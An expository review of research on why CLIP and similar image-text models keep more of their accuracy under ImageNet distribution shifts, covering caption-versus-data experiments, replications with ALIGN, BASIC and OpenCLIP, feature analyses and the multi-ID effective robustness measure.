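Fang and colleagues wrote that no algorithmic technique before CLIP had improved robustness on test sets such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, despite "multiple years of intensive research". Wortsman and colleagues described zero-shot CLIP as the first method to achieve substantial effective robustness consistently across the five shifted sets. The zero-shot argument also explained the earlier failures, because almost all of those techniques had still trained on ImageNet.

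Other large models soon showed the same pattern. Google's ALIGN, trained on more than a billion noisy image-text pairs, followed CLIP within weeks, and *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) credits it with "great robustness" similar to CLIP's. Later that year, Pham, Dai and colleagues introduced a still larger model, BASIC, in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021). Its average accuracy on the shifted sets showed "only a small drop" from its ImageNet score. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) and Fang and colleagues (2022) both called the robustness of these models "unprecedented". Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, wrote of the "seemingly unmatched performance" of such models under shift.

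These replications made the pattern more credible but did little to show which explanation was right, because ALIGN and BASIC resemble CLIP in every respect that might matter. All three were trained on huge web collections with captions and a contrastive loss, and their developers tested them zero-shot. Pham and colleagues also argued from the raw drop in accuracy, which they said was typically under 10% for CLIP and ALIGN and as much as 40% for supervised models. This measure is less informative than effective robustness.

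Researchers who accepted the result could still disagree about its cause. Wortsman and colleagues credited pretraining on large, heterogeneous datasets, and their examples of zero-shot models included a network pretrained on JFT, a dataset without captions.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

The second premise is true of ImageNet's labelled training set, but we can infer little from it about which images and words the model has seen. Pham and colleagues argue that CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC are not zero-shot learners in the older sense, which requires that a model have no training data for the classes it is tested on. For example, if a model learns to connect a web picture of a dog with its filename, "my_golden_retriever.jpg", and later uses that connection to recognise golden retrievers, it has had training data for the class. They prefer the term "zero-shot transfer", which allows relevant supervision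 during pretraining but no labelled examples afterwards.

For CLIP the overlap was partly by design, because the search terms for its training data included the WordNet senses behind ImageNet's classes. Each term could contribute up to 20,000 image-text pairs, while ImageNet averages about 1,280 training photographs per class. CLIP may therefore have trained on more pictures of some ImageNet classes than ordinary classifiers did, although a caption that contains a class name doesn't guarantee that the picture shows that class.

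Wortsman and colleagues avoid calling ImageNet "in-distribution" for zero-shot models because these models do not train on ImageNet's own images. This weakens the argument that CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy shows an ability to ignore misleading patterns. An ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet has an advantage there that it loses on other test sets. CLIP has no such advantage to lose, since ImageNet and the shifted sets all come from outside its training data, so its accuracy should drop less even without that ability. Its higher accuracy on the shifted sets would still be real, but the reason might be that its training data are no further from those sets than from ImageNet.

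### Training-set size

CLIP's robustness might instead come from the size of its training set. The experiments with random subsets of ImageNet are evidence against this, but only up to ImageNet's size. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested a larger scale by training CLIP models on 15 million image-text pairs, half from YFCC (captioned Flickr photographs) and half from LAION (an open collection of web images with their alt-text). Doubling the total to 30 million pairs in the same proportions made the models more accurate but left them on nearly the same line, so their effective robustness barely changed. OpenAI's training set was still about 13 times as large as the 30-million-pair set.

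### Captions or images: a controlled test

Fang and colleagues set out to separate the effect of captions from that of images. They traced ImageNet's training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. This produced ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 photographs with both class labels and captions, and for 94% of them the text contains the name of the class. They trained a CLIP model on the captions and ordinary classifiers on the labels. With all the images, the ordinary classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on fewer images:

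| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

CLIP falls between the two classifiers on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, below both on ImageNet-Sketch, and slightly above both on ObjectNet. Training with captions was not enough on its own to move CLIP above the ImageNet trend line.

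They then kept the varied images and removed almost all the language. They pretrained a network on 15 million YFCC photographs with SimCLR, which uses no text and learns to match altered copies of the same picture. They labeled 1.7 million of the photographs by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, then trained the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on YFCC with full captions. Judged against the ImageNet-Captions classifiers, both models are roughly 4.5 points more accurate under shift than expected, if the averages cover the four shifted sets in the table.

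Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps indirectly because captions let developers assemble varied training sets without labelling images by hand.

They also tested other parts of CLIP's method. Giving the ImageNet-Captions model OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness, so the knowledge of language learned from the 400 million pairs was not enough to make it robust. They varied the prompts in over a hundred experiments, sometimes putting random words around the class name. A few wordings increased effective robustness, but only by making the classifier worse. Mixing the classifier's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on the original and shifted test sets. Contrastive models pretrained on ImageNet's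 images alone, such as SimCLRv2 and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness.

### How far the test reaches

The result is strong evidence that captions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to depart from the linear trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in OpenAI's models, because the test models scored only 31% to 38% on ImageNet, half the accuracy of the best zero-shot CLIP model, and researchers outside OpenAI could not train on its private dataset. Feuer and colleagues warn that a trend among low-accuracy models may not continue at high accuracy when the loss function changes, even if the data stay the same.

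They also found that the way a model learns from captions matters more than Fang and colleagues had suggested. They too searched captions for class names, and compared the resulting classifiers with CLIP models trained on the same collections. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP on LAION and on CC-12M, a set of 12 million web images, but always less robust on YFCC. The YFCC finding seems to conflict with the near-tie that Fang and colleagues reported, but their classifier had first learned from all 15 million photographs without captions, which may account for the difference. In further experiments on YFCC, changing only the rules for matching captions to classes altered robustness by as much as 20%. These results do not restore language supervision as the main cause, because neither method was more robust on every collection, but they do show that the choice of images is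 not the only influence.

Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but neither of their experiments varied diversity alone. ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways, including how people chose the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on six public sources and found that robustness differed by source and by test set. All six gave the same line on ImageNetV2, but Shutterstock's stock photographs did best on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit pictures did best on ObjectNet.

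Models trained on mixtures of sources had less effective robustness on each shifted set than models trained on the best single source for that set, which is evidence against the simple view that diversity causes robustness. When Nguyen and colleagues gradually changed the proportions of YFCC and LAION, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. A training set thus helps with a particular shift if it holds enough of the right images, and adding other images can reduce the benefit. This fits the 2021 paper's second explanation, that CLIP's training data covered the kinds of images in the test sets, better than it fits the claim that CLIP is robust because it was not optimized for ImageNet.

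### Which part of the first reading survived

The experiments with ImageNet-Captions and YFCC leave little support for the idea that zero-shot classification itself makes a model robust. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions classifies images by comparing them with text, as OpenAI's models do, but it falls on the ImageNet line. The YFCC classifier is above the line, even though it has an ordinary last layer and was trained to predict ImageNet's classes. The relevant difference between the two is the source of their training images.

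The narrower claim, that training on ImageNet's labelled photographs reduces a robust model's advantage, has held up much better, because the linear-probe and few-shot comparisons kept the pretrained encoder fixed. Radford and colleagues had also wondered whether zero-shot language models such as the GPT family would show the same robustness. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) supports the claim with results from language models. Those that answered questions zero-shot, or after reading a few examples in the prompt with their weights unchanged, were well above the trend of all other models. Models fine-tuned on a few examples followed nearly the same trend as fully fine-tuned ones, and a GPT model that was robust zero-shot became less robust after fine-tuning.

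Researchers have since tended to attribute the robustness to the training data and to describe fine-tuning as a way of losing it. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024), for example, attributes CLIP's robustness to the diverse distributions in its training data. It also cites evidence that CLIP remains robust when training images similar to the test sets are removed, which would mean that varied data does more than supply near-copies of the test images.

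## Replications with other models and larger testbeds

If CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training data, as the experiments with captions suggest, other groups should be able to reproduce it with other web collections. The choice of collection should also affect which shifted test sets a model handles well. Results from later models support both predictions, though the evidence for the second is less direct.

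These models are easier to compare against a single baseline for average accuracy on the five shifted sets. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted this baseline as a line through the ImageNet-trained models that Taori and colleagues had evaluated. On the logit scale, the line has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99. It predicts that an ordinary model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet will average about 34% on the five sets. The effective robustness values below use this line unless otherwise noted.

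### Larger models from Google

Google trained ALIGN and BASIC on private collections, as OpenAI had done with CLIP. ALIGN learned from about 1.8 billion image-text pairs with only light filtering. BASIC used 6.6 billion pairs, 16 times as many as CLIP, and a network with 3 billion weights. Pham and colleagues compared the best model of each kind:

| Test set | CLIP | ALIGN | BASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
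| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.4 | 85.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 92.2 | 95.7 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 72.2 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.7 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Average expected from the line | 35.3 | 35.5 | 46.8 |
| Effective robustness | +38.4 | +39.5 | +37.3 |

The averages in the table exclude ImageNet, whereas the 84.3% average that Pham and colleagues report for BASIC includes it. CLIP's ObjectNet score is 2.3 points higher here than in Wortsman and colleagues' list, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

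ALIGN closely replicates CLIP's results, matching them to within 0.2 points on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* reports results with CLIP's own prompt templates, so the wording of the prompts cannot explain the match. ALIGN does better than CLIP on renditions and sketches and slightly worse on ImageNet-A.

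BASIC beats CLIP on every test set, by margins from 6.8 points on ImageNet-R to 15.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Its effective robustness is about the same, because the baseline trend line predicts 11.5 points more accuracy under shift at BASIC's ImageNet accuracy than at CLIP's. Scaling up therefore greatly improved relative robustness but not effective robustness.

*LiT* (2021) departs further from CLIP's recipe. Its method, locked-image text tuning, freezes an already trained image encoder and trains only the text encoder to match its features. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, cite it as evidence that training the text encoder alone can give strong zero-shot performance. A zero-shot classifier can therefore work well even if captions did not shape its image features, which agrees with the results Andreassen and colleagues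 obtained by turning BiT into a zero-shot classifier.

### An open model of the same size

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google could inspect the data behind these models. The developers of OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation of CLIP's training method, made a more controlled comparison possible by training the same architectures on LAION-400M, which is public. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) lists scores for two ViT-B/32 models, one trained by OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs and one trained on the 413 million pairs in LAION-400M.

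| Test set | OpenAI | LAION-400M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.38 | 62.94 | −0.44 |
| ImageNetV2 | 55.96 | 55.14 | −0.82 |
| ObjectNet | 44.14 | 43.94 | −0.20 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.24 | 73.48 | +4.24 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 42.32 | 49.39 | +7.07 |
| ImageNet-A | 31.44 | 21.64 | −9.80 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 48.6 | 48.7 | +0.1 |

Average effective robustness is almost identical for the two models, at 23.1 points for OpenAI's and 23.5 for the LAION model, so an independent group reproduced the overall result with different data. On individual sets the models differ by up to 10 points, even though their ImageNet scores are half a point apart. The LAION model is better on drawings and artworks and OpenAI's is better on ImageNet-A, so these differences mostly cancel in the average.

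ALIGN differs from OpenAI's best model in the same directions, scoring higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch and lower on ImageNet-A. The sources do not explain why OpenAI's models do so well on ImageNet-A, but results from two small OpenCLIP models suggest that training data may play a part. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) reports raw ImageNet scores of 34.9% for a ResNet-101 trained on 15 million Flickr photographs from YFCC and 36.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on the web images of CC-12M. The YFCC model scored higher on ImageNet-A (15.7% against 7.6%) but lower on ImageNet-Sketch (8.9% against 23.5%) and ImageNet-R (26.3% against 44.6%).

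Some ImageNet-A images come from Flickr, so a model trained on Flickr photographs may have an advantage on that dataset. But the two networks also differ in depth, and ImageNet-A's images were selected using ResNet-50s, which could put a ResNet-50 at a particular disadvantage. The gap on sketches and renditions is harder to attribute to architecture, because the shallower network scores higher there.

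Crabbé and colleagues and the meta-analysis both report about 60% on ImageNet for the LAION-400M ViT-B/32, nearly 3 points less than Mayilvahanan and colleagues report for what is nominally the same model. A discrepancy like this could explain the gaps of a point or two in the table, but not the 7-point and 10-point gaps.

### Training data and model size

Crabbé and colleagues collected 16 zero-shot CLIP models with five image encoders and six training sets. They reported effective robustness and the average accuracy on the five shifted sets as a share of ImageNet accuracy. Each table cell gives these two figures in that order, with effective robustness in percentage points. Both figures come from their accuracies, which they round to whole percentages, so effective robustness can be off by about a point.

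| Training data | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 / 73% | 24 / 79% | 25 / 79% | 31 / 88% | 38 / 96% |
| LAION-400M | – | – | 25 / 80% | 28 / 84% | 32 / 88% |
| LAION-2B | – | – | 27 / 82% | 30 / 86% | 33 / 89% |
| DataComp | – | – | – | 27 / 83% | 38 / 96% |
| CC-12M | 14 / 75% | – | – | – | – |
| YFCC-15M | 7 / 56% | 9 / 62% | – | – | – |
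| ImageNet-Captions | about 0 / 33–36% | – | – | – | – |
| ImageNet labels (ordinary classifier) | 0 / 43% | 0 / 44% | 1 / 47% | 2 / 51% | – |

All 16 models trained on web or Flickr images are above the line. The effective robustness of OpenAI's models ranges from 21 points with a ResNet-50 to 38 with the larger ViT-L/14, although all of them were trained on the same private dataset. Effective robustness therefore depends on more than the training set, so comparisons between datasets should hold the architecture constant.

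Part of this growth probably comes from ImageNet-A, where scores rise steeply once models are more accurate than a ResNet-50. In the meta-analysis, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 31.4% on ImageNet-A and its ViT-L/14 scores 71.2%, a gain of 40 points, compared with 13 on ImageNet.

More data from the same source made much less difference. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, and models trained on it were between 1 and 6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but their effective robustness was only one or two points higher at each model size. This agrees with the smaller experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which doubling the training data barely changed effective robustness.

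DataComp, a project to find better ways of selecting image-text pairs, had mixed results. Its ViT-L/14 has the highest accuracy in the collection, 79% on ImageNet and 76% on the shifted sets, and matches OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in effective robustness. But its ViT-B/16 has the lowest accuracy of the four models of that size on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues studied the effect of scale more systematically with LAION data and the OpenCLIP code, in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. Char and colleagues summarise the result as a power law that relates zero-shot performance to model size, dataset size and number of training samples processed. Under a power law, multiplying the scale by a given factor always changes performance by the same proportion, so each further gain requires a larger increase in scale than the last.

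Char and colleagues point out that this work treats CLIP's image and text encoders as one model. They trained 30 combinations of image and text encoders on CC-12M and on the smaller CC-3M, and averaged performance over 30 zero-shot tasks, including ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. For most image encoders, performance peaked at a certain text encoder size and fell with larger ones. One pairing with 55% fewer parameters than the standard ViT-B/16 model matched that model's average of 37.7%.

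They traced the decline to overfitting by the text encoder, and applying stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to that encoder alone removed it. Linear probes showed no such decline. These models are small by current standards, and an average over 30 tasks does not measure effective robustness. Even so, a replication with an oversized text encoder could underperform for reasons unrelated to its training images.

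#### The exception

CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions are the only zero-shot models in the collection with no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues supplied three versions, trained on the photographs' titles alone, on titles and descriptions, or on titles, descriptions and tags. All three scored 25% to 28% on ImageNet and 9% or 10% on the shifted sets, where the line predicts 9% to 10%. The models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. These are the same models that Fang and colleagues trained, so the result confirms their measurement with a second metric but is not an independent replication.

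Crabbé and colleagues also fine-tuned the 16 robust models on ImageNet, which typically halved their effective robustness. It fell from 38 to 21 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, and from 25 to 8 for its ViT-B/32. These figures are averages that include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, on which a fine-tuned CLIP model still does far better than ordinary classifiers. The linear probe on OpenAI's best model had almost no effective robustness, but that earlier figure was for ImageNetV2 alone.

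### Inside the robust models

Crabbé and colleagues also asked whether robust models share a trait that a developer could detect without shifted test images. They examined the image encoder's output vector for each ImageNet test image, because a layer-by-layer comparison had shown that zero-shot models and their fine-tuned versions often differ most in the last layer.

In many of the robust models, a few components of this vector were far larger than the rest. Researchers had seen such outlier features in large language models, but Crabbé and colleagues believe they were the first to find them in networks that process only images and are not transformers. They measured the outliers with kurtosis, which for a vector h with mean μ and standard deviation σ is the average of ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴ over all components. The fourth power makes rare, extreme components dominate. Normally distributed components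 give a value of 3, while a vector of 512 numbers in which one is large and the other 511 are equal gives 510.

Most of the robust zero-shot models had a kurtosis well above 3, and fine-tuning lowered it. The ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models had a kurtosis of about 3. The pattern also held for CoCa, a non-CLIP family of image-text models. Fine-tuning a CoCa ViT-L/14 reduced its kurtosis from 15.5 to 4.6 and its effective robustness from 34 to 21 points. When Crabbé and colleagues averaged zero-shot and fine-tuned weights in varying proportions, as WiSE-FT does, kurtosis rose and fell closely with effective robustness.

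Kurtosis is a limited indicator of robustness. Fine-tuned CLIP models have no outlier features, yet many are still 10 to 20 points above the line, so a low value does not mean that a model lacks robustness. A high value is more informative, but every model that had one was trained on large, varied datasets. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that such data cause both the outliers and the robustness. If so, kurtosis indicates the kind of training data and predicts robustness only to the extent that robustness correlates with that kind of data.

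They next checked whether the outliers affect the classifier's decisions. They used singular value decomposition to split the last layer's weight matrix into separate directions in the feature space, then scored each direction by multiplying its weight in the classifier by how strongly images activate it. Every robust zero-shot model had one direction that scored far above average, and fine-tuning made it less dominant. About 20% of the directions accounted for most of the effective robustness, and removing the others hardly changed it. But the ImageNet-Captions models also had dominant directions, so having them does not distinguish robust models from the rest.

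The number of recognisable concepts in the features does not separate robust models from non-robust ones either. Crabbé and colleagues used the Broden dataset, which has 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts such as "street" or "swirly". They counted a concept as encoded if some direction in the features reliably distinguished images with it from images without it. Zero-shot CLIP models encoded many more concepts than ordinary classifiers, but so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models. Training with captions therefore seems to make the features encode more concepts whether or not the model is robust.

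Fine-tuning on ImageNet also changed what the dominant direction encoded. Before fine-tuning, the direction in OpenAI's two smaller vision transformers responded most clearly to textures (meshed, flecked, perforated). Afterward, the concept it encoded best was a martial arts gym in one model and a tennis court in the other.

### Results on ten visual factors

The five test sets give one accuracy score each and do not identify which property of an image causes an error. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2023), by Tu, Deng and Gedeon, gives more detail with a larger testbed of 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models. The CLIP models were trained on either OpenAI's private collection or subsets of LAION with between 80 million and 2 billion image-text pairs. The ImageNet models included ordinary classifiers,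 networks pretrained on much more data, and eight contrastive models trained only on images.

The study used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images with how each one differs from a typical image of its class. Ten of the 16 factors had enough images to analyse. The introduction also mentions lighting, but lighting is not one of the ten, so there is no separate result for it.

Tu and colleagues adapted effective robustness to these factors. They plotted each model's accuracy on the images with a given factor against its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X, and compared CLIP with the trend of the other models.

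| Zero-shot CLIP compared with ImageNet models of equal accuracy | Factors |
|---|---|
| More robust | Subcategory, smaller object, larger object, colour, shape, texture |
| About the same | Background |
| Less robust | Pose, partial view |

The tenth factor, pattern, belongs to none of these groups. Fine-tuned CLIP models did better than zero-shot ones on pattern and partial view, so fine-tuning does not make CLIP worse on every factor.

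CLIP's weakness on pose is surprising, because CLIP is well above the line on ObjectNet, which also has unusual poses. The difference may arise because ImageNet-X images come from the same distribution that the ordinary classifiers trained on. These classifiers saw ImageNet's range of unusual poses during training, which could help them on ImageNet-X but not on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also varies the background and viewpoint, so its score does not measure pose alone.

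The source of the training data mattered here too. LAION models were more robust than OpenAI's on shape but less robust on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, which is further evidence that the source of the data affects robustness more than the amount.

Tu and colleagues also tested the models on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. CLIP models relied on shape more often than the other groups did, even when they had convolutional encoders, a type of network known for relying on texture. This could help them classify sketches. Larger models did not always rely on shape more often. A ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million LAION pairs matched the shape in 54% of its correct answers, compared with 63% for a ViT-B/32 trained on the same pairs.

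Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced the preference for shape to about the level of other models pretrained on large datasets. Fine-tuning at a higher image resolution improved ImageNet accuracy but reduced the shape preference further, another case in which a better ImageNet score came with a loss elsewhere.

#### Confidence and unfamiliar images

Tu and colleagues tested the calibration of CLIP and other ImageNet models on the five naturally shifted sets and a set of video frames. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. Contrary to an earlier finding, CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the others, and their calibration depended on the source and quantity of their training data.

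Temperature scaling helped. It divides a model's scores by a single number, which developers choose on familiar images to make confidence match accuracy. After this adjustment on ImageNet, CLIP's confidence remained reasonably reliable under shift. High accuracy on the five sets is therefore not enough to make a zero-shot model's confidence trustworthy without adjustment.

They also measured how well models could detect pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Among CLIP models from the same source, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at this. OpenAI's models and the LAION models followed two separate trends, as they had on the visual factors.

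### A stricter definition of robustness

A model can have high effective robustness without being very accurate on any test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* defines a robust classifier as one that scores at least 75% on ImageNet and whose average accuracy on the shifted sets is at least 90% of its ImageNet accuracy. The model must meet both thresholds with its features frozen, either as a zero-shot classifier or with a linear probe.

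Of more than 200 models, only ALIGN, BASIC and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 met both conditions on the five natural shifts, and none did on synthetic ones. The first two columns of figures below come from the meta-analysis, and the last two follow from them and the line fitted by Crabbé and colleagues:

| Model | ImageNet | Share kept under shift | Average of the five sets | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
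| ALIGN | 76.4 | 98.2% | 75.0 | +39.5 |
| BASIC | 85.7 | 97.3% | 83.4 | +36.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 93.8% | 70.9 | +36.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.7% | 71.3 | +20.1 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4 | 79.5% | 68.6 | +20.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3 | 76.7% | 48.6 | +23.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 70.7% | 42.3 | +18.9 |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 73.3 | 42.3% | 31.0 | −1.7 |

The figures for BASIC and CLIP differ slightly from those of Pham and colleagues, but both models pass on either version.

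Under the stricter definition, the small CLIP models no longer count as robust, although they are more than 18 points above the line, because they fail both conditions. The model with the highest ImageNet score also fails. Google trained it with a method called Noisy Student, in which one network labels 300 million unlabelled images and a network of equal or larger size learns from them with noise added. Its average accuracy under shift equals that of CLIP ViT-L/14, so a user who cares only about correct answers on new images has no reason to prefer CLIP. It fails because it is 13 points more accurate on ImageNet, so its accuracy falls further under shift.

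The 90% condition thus has the weakness that Taori and colleagues found in any comparison of raw drops. On the line fitted by Crabbé and colleagues, an ordinary model with 60% ImageNet accuracy keeps 39% of that accuracy under shift, and one with 85% keeps 54%. The condition still helps identify models that perform almost equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images, which neither accuracy under shift nor effective robustness measures directly.

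The meta-analysis lists four properties that the three passing models share: contrastive training on images and text, at least 400 million noisy training samples, a large image encoder, and enough training to reach high ImageNet accuracy. It reports that no other model had all four. This is weak evidence about causes, because only three models passed and the fourth property repeats part of the definition of passing.

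Open models trained on LAION show how much depends on that fourth property. In the collection of Crabbé and colleagues, the ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B have the first three properties but narrowly fail both conditions, scoring 73% and 74% on ImageNet and keeping 88% and 89% of that accuracy. The DataComp model with the same architecture passes easily, scoring 79% and keeping 96%. A large encoder and hundreds of millions of captioned images are not enough to guarantee a pass, and the selection of the images seems to explain the difference.

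### Whether the advantage has reached a ceiling

The gap between the baseline trend line and equal accuracy on ImageNet and the shifted set narrows as ImageNet accuracy approaches 100%. A more accurate model may therefore have lower effective robustness only because it had less room to improve.

ImageNetV2 is the best set for this comparison, because it has all 1,000 classes and the most precise baseline. Measured against the ImageNetV2 baseline of Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness is 5.9 points for the best CLIP model, 5.7 for ALIGN and 4.4 for BASIC. If the models were as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, CLIP would have 12.0 points and BASIC 9.5. All three models close a little under half of the gap between the accuracy the baseline predicts and their ImageNet accuracy, so BASIC's lower value is what we would expect if robustness stayed the same while accuracy rose.

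The best models seem much closer to the limit when accuracy is averaged over the five sets. BASIC is only 1.6 points less accurate under shift than on ImageNet, and DataComp's ViT-L/14 is only 3 points less accurate. This average understates the drop, however, because models choose among 200 classes on ImageNet-R instead of 1,000, and BASIC scores 10 points higher there than on ImageNet.

Researchers still use these test sets, though recent work does not always test new or large models. Chopra and colleagues published zero-shot scores in 2026 for smaller CLIP models, which were still well above the ImageNetV2 line. Char and colleagues trained their models on at most 12 million pairs. No large zero-shot model trained on web data has fallen to the line, though the most accurate still have room to improve on individual test sets. BASIC's accuracy drops 9.6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch,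 which has the same 1,000 classes, compared with 16.0 points for CLIP.

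## Re-analysis with more than one in-distribution test set

Like the 2021 study, the replications predict a model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on ImageNet. But ImageNet is in-distribution only for classifiers trained on it, and Shi and colleagues argued that this mismatch can exaggerate CLIP's effective robustness. Two of Shi's coauthors, Nicholas Carlini and Ludwig Schmidt, had also coauthored the study by Taori and colleagues that introduced the measure.

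If a model has low accuracy on ImageNet because it wasn't trained on ImageNet, the baseline predicts low accuracy on the shifted set too. The model can then beat that prediction without any special ability to handle new images. Shi and colleagues call the original measure single-ID effective robustness because it uses the same in-distribution test set for every model, regardless of the model's training data.

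### Swapping the reference test set

To show how much the results depend on the reference set, Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. The ImageNet group included some CLIP models, trained with captions that read "A photo of a" followed by the class name. They plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2, the shifted set, first against ImageNet accuracy and then against accuracy on held-out YFCC images. In both plots, each group lay close to its own straight line.

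With ImageNet as the reference test set, the line for YFCC-trained models was above the line for ImageNet-trained models except at very low accuracies, which is the usual CLIP result. With YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet line was above the YFCC line over most of the range. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same in both plots, but each group seemed robust when the reference images came from the other group's training source.

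The reversal varied in strength across the shifted sets. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models were ahead of the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but about level with them when YFCC was the reference.

The same thing happens without captions or web-scale data. Shi and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's small images with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using three shifted versions of CIFAR-10. Judged from CIFAR-10 accuracy, the ImageNet models averaged 2.6 points of effective robustness, and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. By this measure, ordinary ImageNet training looked like a remedy for distribution shift, though nobody had proposed it as one. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average fell to 0.04.

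However, ImageNetV2 is a debatable choice for the demonstration. Its creators repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, so it is almost in-distribution for ImageNet models. A YFCC test set probably differs from ImageNet more than ImageNetV2 does. ImageNet models would then score relatively badly on YFCC and better on ImageNetV2, and they would appear robust in the plot because ImageNetV2 resembles their training data. The reversal shows that a single reference can mislead, but not that the YFCC plot is any more accurate than the ImageNet one.

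### A plane in place of the line

Shi and colleagues did not choose between the two references. They used both, with one ID test set for each training source, and replaced the baseline line with a function of two accuracies:

baseline(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x is a model's accuracy on the ID test set that matches one training source, such as ImageNet, and y is its accuracy on the set that matches the other, such as LAION. Ordinary least squares regression finds the two weights and the constant b. On the logit scale, the formula is a plane instead of a line as before. Multi-ID effective robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted set minus baseline(x, y).

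To illustrate what changes with an invented example, suppose w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.3, and two models are equally accurate on the shifted set. Model A was trained on ImageNet and model B on web images. For the two single-reference columns, the baseline is a line of slope 1 through the model trained on the reference source.

| Model | ImageNet | Web test set | Shifted set | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Web test set only | Both |
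|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | 61.1% | 0 | +17.1 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 75% | 61.1% | +17.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each model has a 15-point advantage on its own source. B seems far more robust than A with ImageNet alone as the reference, and far less robust with the web test set alone. The plane predicts 61.1% for both, so neither has any effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues assume only that the two ID test sets are close to each other compared with the shifted sets, so neither has to be strictly in-distribution for every model. They reason that photographs from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than they resemble sketches.

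### Training the models and labelling the test sets

Fitting a reliable plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies. If every model's LAION accuracy were a fixed function of its ImageNet accuracy, the regression could not estimate the two weights separately. Shi and colleagues therefore trained most of their models themselves. Their ImageNet classifiers were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 models, plus three vision transformers that others had already trained. Their CLIP models had ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 image encoders and were trained on either YFCC-15M or a random sample of 15 million pairs from LAION-400M.

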